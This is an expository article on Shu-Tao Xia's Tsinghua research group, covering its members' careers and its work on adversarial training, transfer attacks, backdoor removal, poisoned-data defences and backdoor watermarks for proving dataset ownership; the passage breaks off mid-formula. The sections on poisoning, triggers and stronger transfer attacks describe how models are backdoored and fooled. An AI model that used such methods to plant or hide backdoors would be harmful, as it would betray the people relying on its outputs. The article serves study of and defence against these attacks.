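# Shu-Tao Xia's research group in machine-learning security: students and collaborators

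## Who trained in Xia's laboratory and where they went

Shu-Tao Xia (夏树涛) is a coding theorist and a professor at the Shenzhen International Graduate School of Tsinghua University. Since 2019 his research group has published steadily on machine-learning security, the study of how people can make trained models misbehave and how the models' owners can prevent or detect this. Most of this work concerns neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Six people associated with the group did much of the work: Yisen Wang, Yiming Li, Dongxian Wu, Jiawang Bai, Kuofeng Gao and Yang Bai. Wang is now an assistant professor in Beijing, and Jiawang Bai and Yang Bai work for the internet company Tencent. When last recorded, the other three were in research posts in Singapore and Tokyo or still at Tsinghua.

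Their papers share a few terms. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, someone could leave a photo-sorting app untouched but change the pixels of a cat photo, in the right pattern and by amounts too small to see, so that the app files it under "toasters".

A *backdoor*, by contrast, is hidden behaviour inside the model that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. For example, an office door with face recognition might admit staff and turn strangers away, but also open for anyone wearing a certain pair of yellow glasses. The glasses are the trigger, and ordinary testing would miss the problem because nobody would think to test the door while wearing them. *Poisoned data* are training examples that someone has altered to change what a model learns. Spammers do a crude version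 of this when they mark their own junk mail as "not spam" so that the filter learns to let it through. Attackers also commonly use poisoned data to plant backdoors.

### From error-correcting codes to attacked networks

Xia trained as a mathematician. His official Tsinghua University profile, *Shu-Tao Xia*, lists a bachelor's degree from Nankai University in 1992 and a doctorate there in information theory and coding in January 1997. Coding theory studies how to add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can detect and correct errors from transmission or storage. Xia spent a year as a visiting scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and joined Tsinghua's Shenzhen campus in January 2004. He became a professor in 2007 and a doctoral supervisor in 2009, and he now directs the school's Institute of Computer Science and Technology.

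Xia never stopped working on coding theory. He teaches graduate courses in information theory and channel coding, and six of the twelve projects he lists as leader are National Natural Science Foundation grants on codes or their applications, running almost without a break from 2005 to 2025. His profile lists four research areas: information theory and coding, machine learning, computer vision, and AI security. Only one of the twelve projects is close to AI security, a Shenzhen grant of 2 million yuan (2023–2025) for protecting facial information on smart devices. The security papers therefore probably depended more on the students who wrote them than on any grant programme of Xia's, although the students may have used company money or grants not listed on the profile.

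The publication list on the same profile shows when the turn happened. Yisen Wang first appears there in March 2016, on a paper about coding for TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic. Four months later Wang was first author of *Bernoulli random forests*. A random forest predicts by letting many decision trees vote, each grown with some randomness. Theorists had proved that certain simplified forests are consistent, meaning that they approach the best possible prediction as data accumulate, but the forests practitioners used worked better and lacked such proofs. Wang, Xia and their co-authors set out to develop a forest that was provably consistent and also worked well in practice.

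In 2017 Wang and Xia co-authored two papers, led by Qingtao Tang, that used the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. Statisticians use it to keep a few extreme values from distorting the result. Work followed in 2018 on *noisy labels*, which are incorrect labels, such as "dog" for a wolf. Large datasets contain many of them, and a big enough network will memorise them along with the correct ones.

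Xia's list has two noisy-label papers from 2018. In *Dimensionality-driven learning with noisy labels*, Xingjun Ma, Wang and colleagues used the dimensionality of a network's internal representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spread out, to judge when the network had begun to memorise bad labels. *Iterative learning with open-set noisy labels*, with Wang as first author, addresses a harder case, in which the true subject of an image falls outside every available category. An example is a horse in a collection that has labels only for cats and dogs, where relabelling cannot fix the error. The method alternates between picking out suspect examples and retraining with less weight on them.

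These papers came from Wang's visits to other universities as much as from work in Shenzhen. Wang lists visits to James Bailey at the University of Melbourne and to Le Song and Hongyuan Zha at Georgia Tech, and all three hosts are co-authors of the open-set paper. The Melbourne collaboration had begun a year earlier, with a 2017 paper on measuring correlation that Bailey and Ma wrote with Wang and Xia. It also continued after Xia's work on noisy labels ended. Peking University's *Yisen Wang* (2020) includes two noisy-label papers, from 2019 and 2020, that Wang wrote with Ma, Bailey and others but without Xia.

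Xia's first listed paper on adversarial examples, *Hilbert-based generative defense for adversarial examples*, followed in autumn 2019. Yang Bai and Yan Feng were equal first authors, and Wang, Tao Dai, Xia and Yong Jiang were named after them. The number of listed papers on adversarial examples rose from one in 2019 to seven in 2020, and Wu, Yang Bai or Jiawang Bai led four of the seven.

To some extent, the group's research moved from outliers to wrong labels to deliberately altered inputs, and Wang worked on all three. But the group never worked only on corrupted data. In 2019 alone, its members also published on grassland degradation, advertising and the sharpening of low-resolution images.

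According to Jiawang Bai's page on the bibliography site dblp, he and Yiming Li began with a 2019 preprint on "multinomial" random forests, whose subtitle is nearly the same as that of Wang's paper from three years earlier. By 2020 they had co-written a paper on an attack against image search and an early proposal for marking datasets with backdoors.

### How supervision worked

Doctoral students in the group often had more than one adviser, and sometimes the second was a recent graduate. Dongxian Wu names Xia and Yisen Wang as co-advisers. Yang Bai names Yong Jiang and Xia as advisers, with Wang as co-supervisor. Wang had finished a doctorate only in 2018 and became a supervisor perhaps two years later. On Yang Bai's papers, Wang's name moved from the middle of the author list in 2019 and 2020 to the end in 2021, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher in machine learning. Peking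 University's 2020 page also marks Wang's name on both of Wu's best-known papers with a hash sign, which commonly indicates the corresponding author.

Jiang, a professor, has published with Xia since 2005, if he is the "Y. Jiang" on a paper of that year about undetected errors in binary codes. He has also worked with Xia on Internet routing and network security. He seems to have co-advised only some of the students. He is a coauthor of all five papers on Xia's list with Yang Bai as first author, but of none of Wu's two or Gao's three first-author papers, which fits what Wu and Gao write about their advisers.

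That pattern helps with the three people whose supervisor is harder to identify. For Yisen Wang, neither Peking University nor Wang's own laboratory page names a doctoral adviser, but Xia is the most likely candidate. Wang is first author of six papers on Xia's list, all from 2016 to 2018, and Jiang is not a coauthor on any of them. Wang's best-known first-author papers from 2019 onwards do not include Xia, as one would expect after graduation.

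The evidence that Xia advised Jiawang Bai is stronger, though still indirect. Xia co-authored every paper by Jiawang Bai that dblp lists from 2019 to 2022, and every paper from any year with Jiawang Bai as first author. Yiming Li's six first-author papers on Xia's list all include both Jiang and Xia, so Li probably had the same two advisers as Yang Bai. The advisers of all three students are still inferred, because co-authorship does not prove supervision and a department can assign an official adviser who rarely appears on papers.

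Companies provided a third kind of supervision. Yang Bai interned at two Tencent laboratories, AI Lab and Zhuque Lab, from July to November 2019 and from February to June 2022, and took a permanent job at the company the month after receiving the doctorate. Kuofeng Gao, a doctoral student of Xia's, interned from 2023 to 2024 in the Tencent group that develops the Hunyuan models. His advisers there, Zhifeng Li and Wei Liu, also co-authored research with him.

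Former students went on to work with later ones, much as Wang had. After moving to Tencent, Yang Bai shared first authorship with Gao on a 2023 defence against backdoors. In *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how to defeat dataset ownership verification, the practice of testing whether a suspect model learned from a protected dataset. The paper's two corresponding authors were Jiawang Bai, by then at Tencent, and Yiming Li, who was by then in Singapore and had helped to develop the kind of protection that the paper attacks.

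### Where the six are now

Wang has the most settled position. By September 2020 he was an assistant professor at Peking University, and his Tsinghua thesis had won Tsinghua's award for outstanding doctoral dissertations. His current Peking University profile, *Yisen Wang*, still lists him as an assistant professor and doctoral supervisor. It lists the theory of self-supervised learning (learning from data without human labels) as his first interest and trustworthy machine learning as his second. It is unclear what he did between his doctorate in 2018 and the first record of his Peking post in 2020.

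Boheng Li, a doctoral student at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, recalls collaborating with "Dr. Yiming Li" during an internship at Zhejiang University's State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security between April 2023 and June 2024. This suggests but does not confirm that Yiming Li worked there. Yiming Li was then a research fellow in Tianwei Zhang's group at NTU in 2024–2025 and is now a research fellow elsewhere in the university, according to the group's staff page, *Current Students and Staffs*.

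Gao's and Wu's personal pages are probably out of date. Gao's last news item is from February 2024. The copyright-evasion paper, first released in May 2025, still listed him at Tsinghua in Shenzhen, and a journal published it in 2026 with the same seven authors. He could easily have graduated since. Wu's undated page describes a postdoctoral post at the University of Tokyo under Masashi Sugiyama. A paper that a journal accepted in May 2023 lists Wu, Xia and Sugiyama among its authors, which fits a stay in Tokyo around that time. It is unclear where Wu went afterwards.

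Jiawang Bai co-authored Tencent's technical reports on Hunyuan models in 2024 and 2025, and Gao and colleagues listed Bai's affiliation as Tencent in Shenzhen.

| Person | Doctoral adviser | Doctorate | Earliest post found | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yisen Wang | Not named; probably Xia | 2018 | Assistant professor, Peking University, by September 2020 | The same (undated, 2021 or later) |
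| Dongxian Wu | Xia and Yisen Wang | Date not given | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Tokyo | The same (undated) |
| Yang Bai | Yong Jiang and Xia; Yisen Wang co-supervised | June 2022 | Tencent, July 2022 | Senior research scientist, Tencent (undated) |
| Yiming Li | Not named; probably Jiang and Xia | Date not given; probably by 2024 | Possibly Zhejiang University, 2023–2024; research fellow, NTU, from 2024 | Research fellow, NTU, 2025 |
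| Jiawang Bai | Not named; probably Xia | Date not given | Tencent, probably by 2024 | Tencent, Shenzhen, May 2025 |
| Kuofeng Gao | Xia | In progress when last recorded | None found | Tsinghua, Shenzhen, May 2025 |

### How often they published together

Xia's English profile lists 157 papers, of which 110 are on machine learning, vision and security and 47 are on coding and networks. The counts below cover both groups, and one paper can count toward more than one person's total.

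| Co-author | Papers with Xia on the English list | First and last year |
|---|---|---|
| Yong Jiang | 36 | 2005–2024 |
| Yiming Li | 18 | 2020–2024 |
| Yisen Wang | 17 | 2016–2023 |
| Jiawang Bai | 11 | 2020–2024 |
| Zhifeng Li | 9 | 2021–2024 |
| Yang Bai | 8 | 2019–2024 |
| Dongxian Wu | 7 | 2020–2023 |
| Kuofeng Gao | 7 | 2022–2024 |
| Xingjun Ma | 6 | 2017–2022 |
| Baoyuan Wu | 4 | 2021–2024 |
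| Wei Liu | 4 | 2022–2024 |

Jiang's total is made up of 29 papers in the first part of the list and 7 in the second. It includes four coding papers that give only the initial "Y.". One study of model theft is listed as both a workshop paper and a conference paper, so it is counted twice in the totals of both Jiang and Yiming Li.

The outside collaborations overlap a good deal, and most came through particular students. Zhifeng Li co-authored nine papers with the group, including all four of Wei Liu's and three of Baoyuan Wu's four. Jiawang Bai was first author on five of the nine. Wu's work with the group includes attacks on a model's stored weights, the numbers it learns in training. Ma's connection was through Yisen Wang, who co-authored five of their six papers; Yiming Li led the sixth, a 2022 backdoor study.

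These figures are minimums because the list is a selection. Xia reports more than 200 papers, and his Chinese profile, Tsinghua University's *夏树涛*, runs to March 2025 and includes work missing from the English version, such as a 2024 backdoor paper with Zhifeng Li. The copyright-evasion paper would give Zhifeng Li another, and the 2020 proposal for marking datasets, also absent from the English list, would raise Baoyuan Wu's count from four to five.

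## Making networks resist altered inputs

The standard defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which trains a network on these examples so that it learns to resist them. Yisen Wang, Dongxian Wu, Yang Bai and Xingjun Ma worked on improving this method.

Mathematically, adversarial training puts one problem inside another:

min over w of ρ(w), where ρ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ′; w), yᵢ), taking each maximum over all xᵢ′ with ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

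Here w stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label and xᵢ′ is an altered copy. The loss ℓ grows as the network's output f gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the most damaging change to each image within the limit ε. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low on these altered images. In most of the experiments below, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change it by at most 8.

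Researchers judge the result by *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The choice of attack can change which method scores higher. In 2020 Wang, Ma and four co-authors proposed MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasizes images the network already gets wrong. On a large network, MART reached 58.56% against a common attack called PGD, compared with 56.10% for ordinary adversarial training. Against AutoAttack, a tougher test that combines four attacks, MART reached 51.10% and the ordinary method 52.60%.

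### Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs

Those figures come from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which is mainly about a different problem, the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. Wu, Xia and Wang trained a medium-sized network for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images but only 43% on new ones. Ordinary training on unaltered images leaves a gap of less than 10 points. The network resisted attacks on new images best after 103 passes, and more training made it worse, a decline known as *robust overfitting*.

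Wu, Xia and Wang looked for the cause in the *weight loss landscape*, which describes how the loss changes when the weights change instead of the pixels. Small weight changes barely raise the loss in a flat landscape but raise it a lot in a sharp one.

To measure flatness, they moved the weights in random directions and made fresh adversarial examples for each altered network. Two earlier teams had failed to find the expected link, but they had reused examples made for the original network, which understates the loss. With fresh examples, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked, then sharpened as the gap widened. Training methods with smaller gaps also had flatter landscapes.

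Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), builds flatness into training by adding a second attacker, who changes the weights:

min over w, max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

The change to the weights is v, and γ limits its size. The quantity ρ(w + v) equals ρ(w), the usual adversarial loss, plus the difference ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), which measures sharpness, so the training reduces both. The first attacker alters each image separately, while the second must find a single change to the weights that raises the loss over a whole batch of images.

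The limit for each layer is γ times the layer's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If γ is 0.005, the change to a layer with a norm of 10 can have a norm of at most 0.05. For a layer with a norm of 2, the limit is 0.01.

A relative limit makes sense because the scale of a layer can be arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The first layer's norm then rises from 10 to 100 and its limit from 0.05 to 0.5, which is still half a percent of the norm. A fixed limit of 0.05 would become ten times stricter relative to the norm, even though the network behaves exactly as before.

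In each training step, the method alters the images and then finds a harmful change to the weights. It computes the training update at the changed weights, applies it, and then removes the harmful change. This adds about 8% to the training time.

Wu, Xia and Wang tested AWP on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photos in 100 classes) and on SVHN (photos of house numbers). They used six attacks on the large CIFAR-10 networks, including AutoAttack and one that can only query the model. The table gives the AutoAttack results with γ set to 0.005. TRADES penalises a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly. The last two methods use extra data. Pre-training starts from a network trained on other images, and RST adds unlabelled images.

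| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images, without → with AWP | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.07% → 85.57% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 51.10% → 54.23% |
| Pre-training | 87.89% → 88.33% | 54.92% → 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69% → 88.25% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

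AWP improved every method by 0.5 to 3.1 points. These gains are modest but more believable than larger gains measured under weaker attacks, and they put AWP first on AutoAttack's public leaderboard at the time.

The smaller networks gained more, especially at the end of training. On SVHN, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 53.36% to 59.12% at its best point and from 44.49% to 55.87% at the end. On CIFAR-100, the best result rose from 27.22% to 30.71% and the final one from 20.82% to 30.28%.

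### Why attacks transfer between networks

Earlier in 2020, Wu had found a weakness in the design of the networks themselves. An attacker often cannot see inside the model they want to fool, but they can build adversarial examples on their own model and try them on the target. These examples often work on the target too, which is called *transfer*.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020), by Wu, Wang, Xia, Ma and colleagues, traced part of this to *skip connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. A block that would otherwise compute f(z) from an input z then produces z + f(z). Skip connections made very deep networks practical, and many image models use them.

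Attackers rely on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each pixel. In a network with skip connections, the gradient reaches the pixels along many routes, some through the processing blocks and some through the shortcuts around them. Wu and Wang's team gave less weight to the gradient that came through the blocks. Adversarial examples made this way fooled other networks more often, perhaps because the blocks carry more information specific to one network.

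The team tested this on 5,000 photos from ImageNet, a large image collection, changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. Altered photos made using a network called DenseNet-201 fooled Inception V3, a network of a different design, 36.01% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 65.48% with the adjusted one. With ResNet-152, the rate rose from 26.56% to 44.84%, and with the much shallower ResNet-18, it rose only from 23.23% to 28.92%.

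Wu and colleagues also noticed that, within a family of networks, those with more skip connections produced adversarial examples that transferred better. This is weaker evidence than the adjusted-gradient result, because networks with more skip connections are also deeper, whereas adjusting the gradient leaves the network unchanged. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extended the finding about skip connections.

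### Suppressing the channels that attacks switch on

Yang Bai looked for a defence inside the network. Each layer of an image network has many *channels*, each responding to a particular pattern, such as fur or a curved edge. Ma, Wang and others had already reported in 2018 that adversarial examples leave an unusual trace inside a network. They found it using the same idea of dimensionality that they applied to noisy labels.

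In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial images activated a network's channels more strongly than ordinary images did. They also activated the channels more evenly, including ones that ordinary images of the same class rarely used. Adversarial training corrected the difference in strength but only partly corrected the difference in evenness.

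Their method, CAS, adds a small classifier to a layer inside the network and trains the two together. The classifier averages each channel over the whole image, predicts the object's class from these averages, and so learns how much each channel matters for each class. During training, CAS multiplies each channel by its importance for the correct class. When the network is in use, the correct class is unknown, so CAS uses the class the small classifier predicts.

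Adding CAS to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.27% to 86.79%. Robust accuracy rose from 46.50% to 48.88% against the PGD attack and from 48.97% to 53.33% against the CW attack. The suppression itself seemed to matter, since accuracy against PGD fell to 44.20% with the small classifier but no suppression.

Other results from Bai and colleagues look less plausible. Against NAttack, which only queries the model, robust accuracy rose from 45.05% to 83.32%, close to the score on unaltered images. Against AutoAttack, it rose only from 41.90% to 44.74% at the end of training, and from 46.58% to 47.40% at the best point. When a defence looks almost perfect against one attack and barely better against another, it has often made the first attack fail without making the network much more robust. Bai and colleagues took the AutoAttack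 gains as a sign that the improvement was real. CAS also scored 46.27%, compared with 43.35% for ordinary adversarial training, against an attack that Ma had helped design to expose overestimated robustness.

*CIFS* (2021), which proposes a rival defence based on channels, tested CAS against attacks that varied in how much they targeted its small classifiers and how much they targeted the final answer. An attack that ignored the small classifiers clearly failed, since the CAS network scored 88.45%, higher than its 86.73% on unaltered images. When the attack concentrated on one of the small classifiers, accuracy fell to 45.29%, slightly below the 46.62% of a network without CAS.

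Two later papers with competing methods, *FACM* (2022) and *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), also tested CAS under AutoAttack.

| Test | Training method and network | Without CAS | With CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, end of training | Ordinary adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 41.90% | 44.74% |
| *CIFS*, end of training | Ordinary adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 44.00% | 42.70% |
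| *FACM* | TRADES, small WideResNet | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* | Ordinary adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 44.11% | 44.23% |

None of the three retests found a gain of more than about a tenth of a point, so CAS probably adds little or no protection against a strong attacker. However, all three come from people promoting a rival method, and *CIFS* used a reduced version of AutoAttack on 2,000 images.

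### From altered inputs to hidden backdoors

Wu and Wang (2021) also used weight perturbation to remove backdoors from trained networks, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. Xia is not an author. Wu did the work as an intern at Peking University while a student at Tsinghua.

Wu and Wang considered someone who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. They looked for small relative changes to the network's *neurons*, its basic computing units, that would make it misclassify ordinary images. Networks with backdoors were easier to disrupt this way than clean ones, and they tended to give the answer the attacker had planted, even though no trigger was present. Their explanation is that the neurons behind a backdoor are almost inactive on ordinary images, and the changes activate them. In the earlier office door example, such changes could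 make the door open for strangers who are not wearing the yellow glasses.

The method uses this fragility to find the neurons to remove. Every neuron starts with a score of 1, and the method adjusts the scores to balance accuracy on clean images against stability when an adversary disturbs the neurons. It then removes the neurons whose scores have fallen below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred clean images are enough to set the scores.

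Wu and Wang tested the method against six backdoor attacks, using 500 clean images from CIFAR-10. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. On average, this rate fell by 96.44 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.47 points. For BadNets, a well-known attack with a fixed trigger, the success rate fell from 99.97% to 0.45%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 93.73% to 90.20%. Retraining the whole network on the same 500 images reduced the average success rate almost as much, by 94.55 points, but reduced accuracy by 7.04 points. All six attacks were older than the defence, so the method might do worse against an attacker who had planned for it.

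### Does flatness explain robustness?

Neuron pruning requires only that some neurons be fragile, but the case for AWP rests on a larger claim, that flat landscapes help robustness carry over to new images. However, Wu, Xia and Wang found that stopping training early gave the flattest landscape of the methods they compared but not the best robust accuracy on new images, because the network had not yet learned enough. Similarly, very large weight changes, with γ at 0.02, gave the flattest landscape but lowered robust accuracy on both training and new images. They concluded that flatness narrows the gap in robust accuracy between training and new images, but improves the final result only if the network also does well in training.

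Their theoretical argument is also fairly loose. It relies on a known bound on the gap, and that bound depends on the average harm from random changes to the weights. AWP reduces the worst harm, which is always at least as large as the average. But in their experiments, random changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the landscape as much as AWP did with changes of half a percent of that size. The theory gives a reason to expect some benefit but does not explain why such small worst-case changes work so well.

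*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) offers the simpler explanation that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it, perhaps because the network used capacity to resist them. Wu, Xia and Wang's figures mostly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 10.3 points, from 44.44% to 54.73%. At the best point in training, in a run with a smaller γ, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39%. Stopping ordinary training at the right moment can therefore give most of the benefit without AWP, but not all.

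*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether flatter models are always more robust. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an argument that adversarial examples can also lie in flat regions, where the model is confident but wrong. On that view, flatness protects only against changes within a limited distance.

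*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines a kind of adversarial training that requires less computation, building each adversarial example in a single step. Networks trained this way sometimes lose their robustness abruptly. The training loss was almost flat along the path from the robust weights to the collapsed ones, so a network can become fragile with little change in its loss. A flat training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, though this does not refute Wu, Xia and Wang, who trained with ten-step attacks.

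AWP is now an established tool, though its usefulness is better supported than the original explanation of why it works. *SAFE* (2026) applies it, with the same limit for each layer, to brain-computer interfaces that learn from several users without pooling their data. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses it to prepare networks for having their weights rounded to save memory, since rounding is also a small change to the weights. *GRAPE* (2026) treats AWP as a typical way to stabilise robust training, but criticises such methods for keeping the network's structure fixed, and instead lets the network grow during training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still cites the 2020 paper for the link between flatness and robustness.

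Wang's later research returns to why robust overfitting happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which probably comes from Wang's group at Peking University, counts flatness among the remedies but explains the overfitting by what the network learns. It focuses on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. According to this account, a network learns more of these shared features until its robust accuracy peaks, then relies increasingly on features specific to one class. The overfitting is severe when the attacker may change the input by up to 8/255, but much milder at 2/255. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that comes to depend on narrower features could also end up with a sharper loss landscape.

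## Detecting backdoors and using them to prove data ownership

Neuron pruning repairs a model that already has a backdoor. Yiming Li, working mainly with Xia and Yong Jiang, studied more broadly how backdoors get into models and how to keep them out. Li also found that the owner of a dataset can plant a backdoor in the data and later check whether someone else's model has picked it up.

### How the group classified attacks and defences

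Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, surveyed the field. Their revised text covers papers up to early 2022. It treats attacks that use poisoned data as one mathematical problem:

min over t and w of S + λ₁B + λ₂P

Here t is the trigger and w is the model's weights. S is the share of ordinary images that the model gets wrong, B is the share of images with the trigger on which the backdoor fails, and P is the share of poisoned training images that a person or program could detect. The attacker wants all three to be small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much B and P matter. The BadNets attack has λ₂ = 0 because it stamps a visible patch on the images and doesn't try to hide it.

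The survey also sorts attacks by their labels and triggers. In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so checking the labels reveals no mistakes, but these attacks are usually less effective. Some newer attacks use a different trigger for each image, which defeats the many defences that search for one repeated pattern.

To explain defences, Li and colleagues compare a backdoor to a lock and the trigger to its key. An attack needs a lock, a key and a match between them, so a defender can interfere with any of the three. The table applies this comparison to the office door that opens for anyone in yellow glasses.

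| Aim | Types of defence in the survey | At the office door |
|---|---|---|
| Break the match | Altering inputs before they reach the model | Flip or shrink each camera image |
| Remove the backdoor or stop it forming | Repairing the model; reconstructing the trigger and cancelling its effect; rejecting infected models; weakening or filtering out poisoned training data | Retrain the door on clean photos |
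| Remove the trigger | Filtering suspicious inputs while the model is in use | Turn away anyone whose photo looks suspicious |

Flipping and shrinking can work because many backdoors respond only to a trigger of the right shape in the right place. Li, Jiang, Zhifeng Li and Xia reported this in an earlier paper on physical-world attacks. Wu and Wang's pruning is one of the repairs in the second row.

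Li and colleagues concluded that later attacks had beaten almost all of these defences. A few other defences have a mathematical guarantee, but they usually perform worse in practice because their assumptions rarely hold.

The survey's mathematical framework and list of test datasets are limited to image classification, and it describes attacks on language, speech and other tasks only briefly. It does not cover backdoors in vision-language models, which the group studied later. It reports no experiments of its own, so a reader cannot tell which defence works best under equal conditions.

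### Training a clean model on poisoned data

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents ASD, a defence for people who have to train on data from an untrusted source. The defender controls the training but does not know which images are poisoned. ASD sorts the images into a trusted pool and a suspect pool, and updates both throughout training.

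The network learns from the trusted images with their labels and from the suspect images without their labels. For example, an attacker might add a yellow square to a photo of a dog and label it "cat" so that the network learns to associate yellow squares with cats. Removing the label prevents the network from learning this link, but it can still learn from the rest of the picture.

ASD starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. On CIFAR-10, it then sorts the rest in three stages:

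1. For the first 60 passes over the data, the trusted pool grows by ten images per class every five passes. ASD picks the images with the lowest loss, meaning those whose labels best fit what the network has learned so far.
2. For the next 30 passes, ASD trusts the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Poisoned images usually share one label, so a quota for each class would force some of them into the trusted pool.
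3. In the last 30 passes, ASD looks for clean images that are hard to learn, such as a cat half hidden behind a curtain. Their loss is high, just like that of the poisoned images.

To separate the two kinds of high-loss image, ASD copies the network and trains the copy for one pass on the whole dataset, labels included. Networks learn triggers very quickly, so if a poisoned photo and the half-hidden cat both start with a loss of 5, the poisoned photo's loss might drop to 0.1 and the cat's only to 4.5. ASD adds the images with the smallest drops to the trusted pool and discards the copy. Without this third stage, accuracy on clean images reached only about 80%.

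Gao and colleagues tested ASD against six attacks. The table gives the averages on CIFAR-10 for ASD and two other defences that work during training.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 99.4% | Not given |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 88.7% | 2.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Decoupling-based defence | 91.5% | 17.0% | 12.7 hours |
| ASD | 93.3% | 1.1% | 2.8 hours |

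Both competing defences came from people close to the group. Xingjun Ma co-wrote the paper on anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside the images that a network learns fastest and later makes the network unlearn them. Yiming Li and Baoyuan Wu co-wrote the paper on the decoupling-based defence, which first learns from the images without labels. That defence stopped five of the attacks almost completely but let the sixth succeed every time, so its average attack success rate of 17% is misleading.

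ASD's effectiveness depends on how many of its 100 starting images are poisoned. In a test of four attacks, none succeeded more than 4.1% of the time when three of the images were poisoned, but two succeeded about 99% of the time when four were. A defender who cannot confirm that any image in the dataset is clean can instead start with 100 clean images from another collection, which kept attack success at or below 3.5%.

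Gao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against ASD, but it succeeded only 1.4% of the time. They had tuned its trigger on a separate clean network and suspect that it did not transfer well to the defended one. A better-designed attack might therefore succeed more often.

Their main comparison covers 90 combinations of attack, defence and dataset. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark built by Baoyuan Wu's team, tests 20 attacks against 32 defences in 11,492 evaluations. A shared benchmark is useful because the inventors of a defence otherwise choose the attacks, settings and competing defences used to test it. This one is not fully independent, since Wu has also co-written defences, some of them with Li.

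### Marking a dataset to catch unauthorised use

Models reliably learn backdoors from a small share of their training data, which also makes backdoors useful as evidence of what data a model was trained on. Many public datasets may be used for research but not commercially. A dataset owner who suspects a company of breaking this rule usually cannot inspect the company's training data and can only send inputs to its model.

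The group first proposed using backdoors to prove data ownership in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020), which Li wrote with Jiawang Bai, Baoyuan Wu and others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) developed the method further in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*. Before releasing the dataset, the owner adds a trigger to some of the images (10% in the main experiments) and changes their labels to a chosen target class. A model trained on the data should then predict that class whenever the trigger appears.

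To test a suspect model, the owner takes ordinary images from other classes and makes a copy of each with the trigger added. The owner then compares two hypotheses:

H₀: P₁ = P₀ + τ

H₁: P₁ > P₀ + τ

P₀ is the probability that the model gives the target class for the plain image, P₁ is the same probability for the copy with the trigger, and τ is a required margin. The owner must reject H₀ before claiming that the model learned from the dataset.

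For example, suppose the owner of a bird dataset chose "robin" as the target class. A suspect model gives a photo of a crow a 0.05 probability of being a robin. Adding the trigger raises that probability to 0.85, an increase of 0.80, which exceeds a margin of 0.2.

With only one pair, the owner could have happened to pick a photo that the model easily mistakes for a robin, and could not tell how much the difference varies between photos. Li and colleagues therefore used 100 pairs and a paired t-test, which divides the average excess over the margin by its standard error.

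If the 100 differences average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√100 = 0.03 and t = (0.80 − 0.20)/0.03 = 20. At the usual 5% significance level, the owner needs a t of about 1.66. If the differences averaged 0.22 instead, t would be (0.22 − 0.20)/0.03 = 0.67, too low to support the owner's claim.

Li and colleagues also worked out how well the mark must survive in the suspect model for the test to succeed:

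√(m − 1) × (W − β − τ) > t* × √(W − W²)

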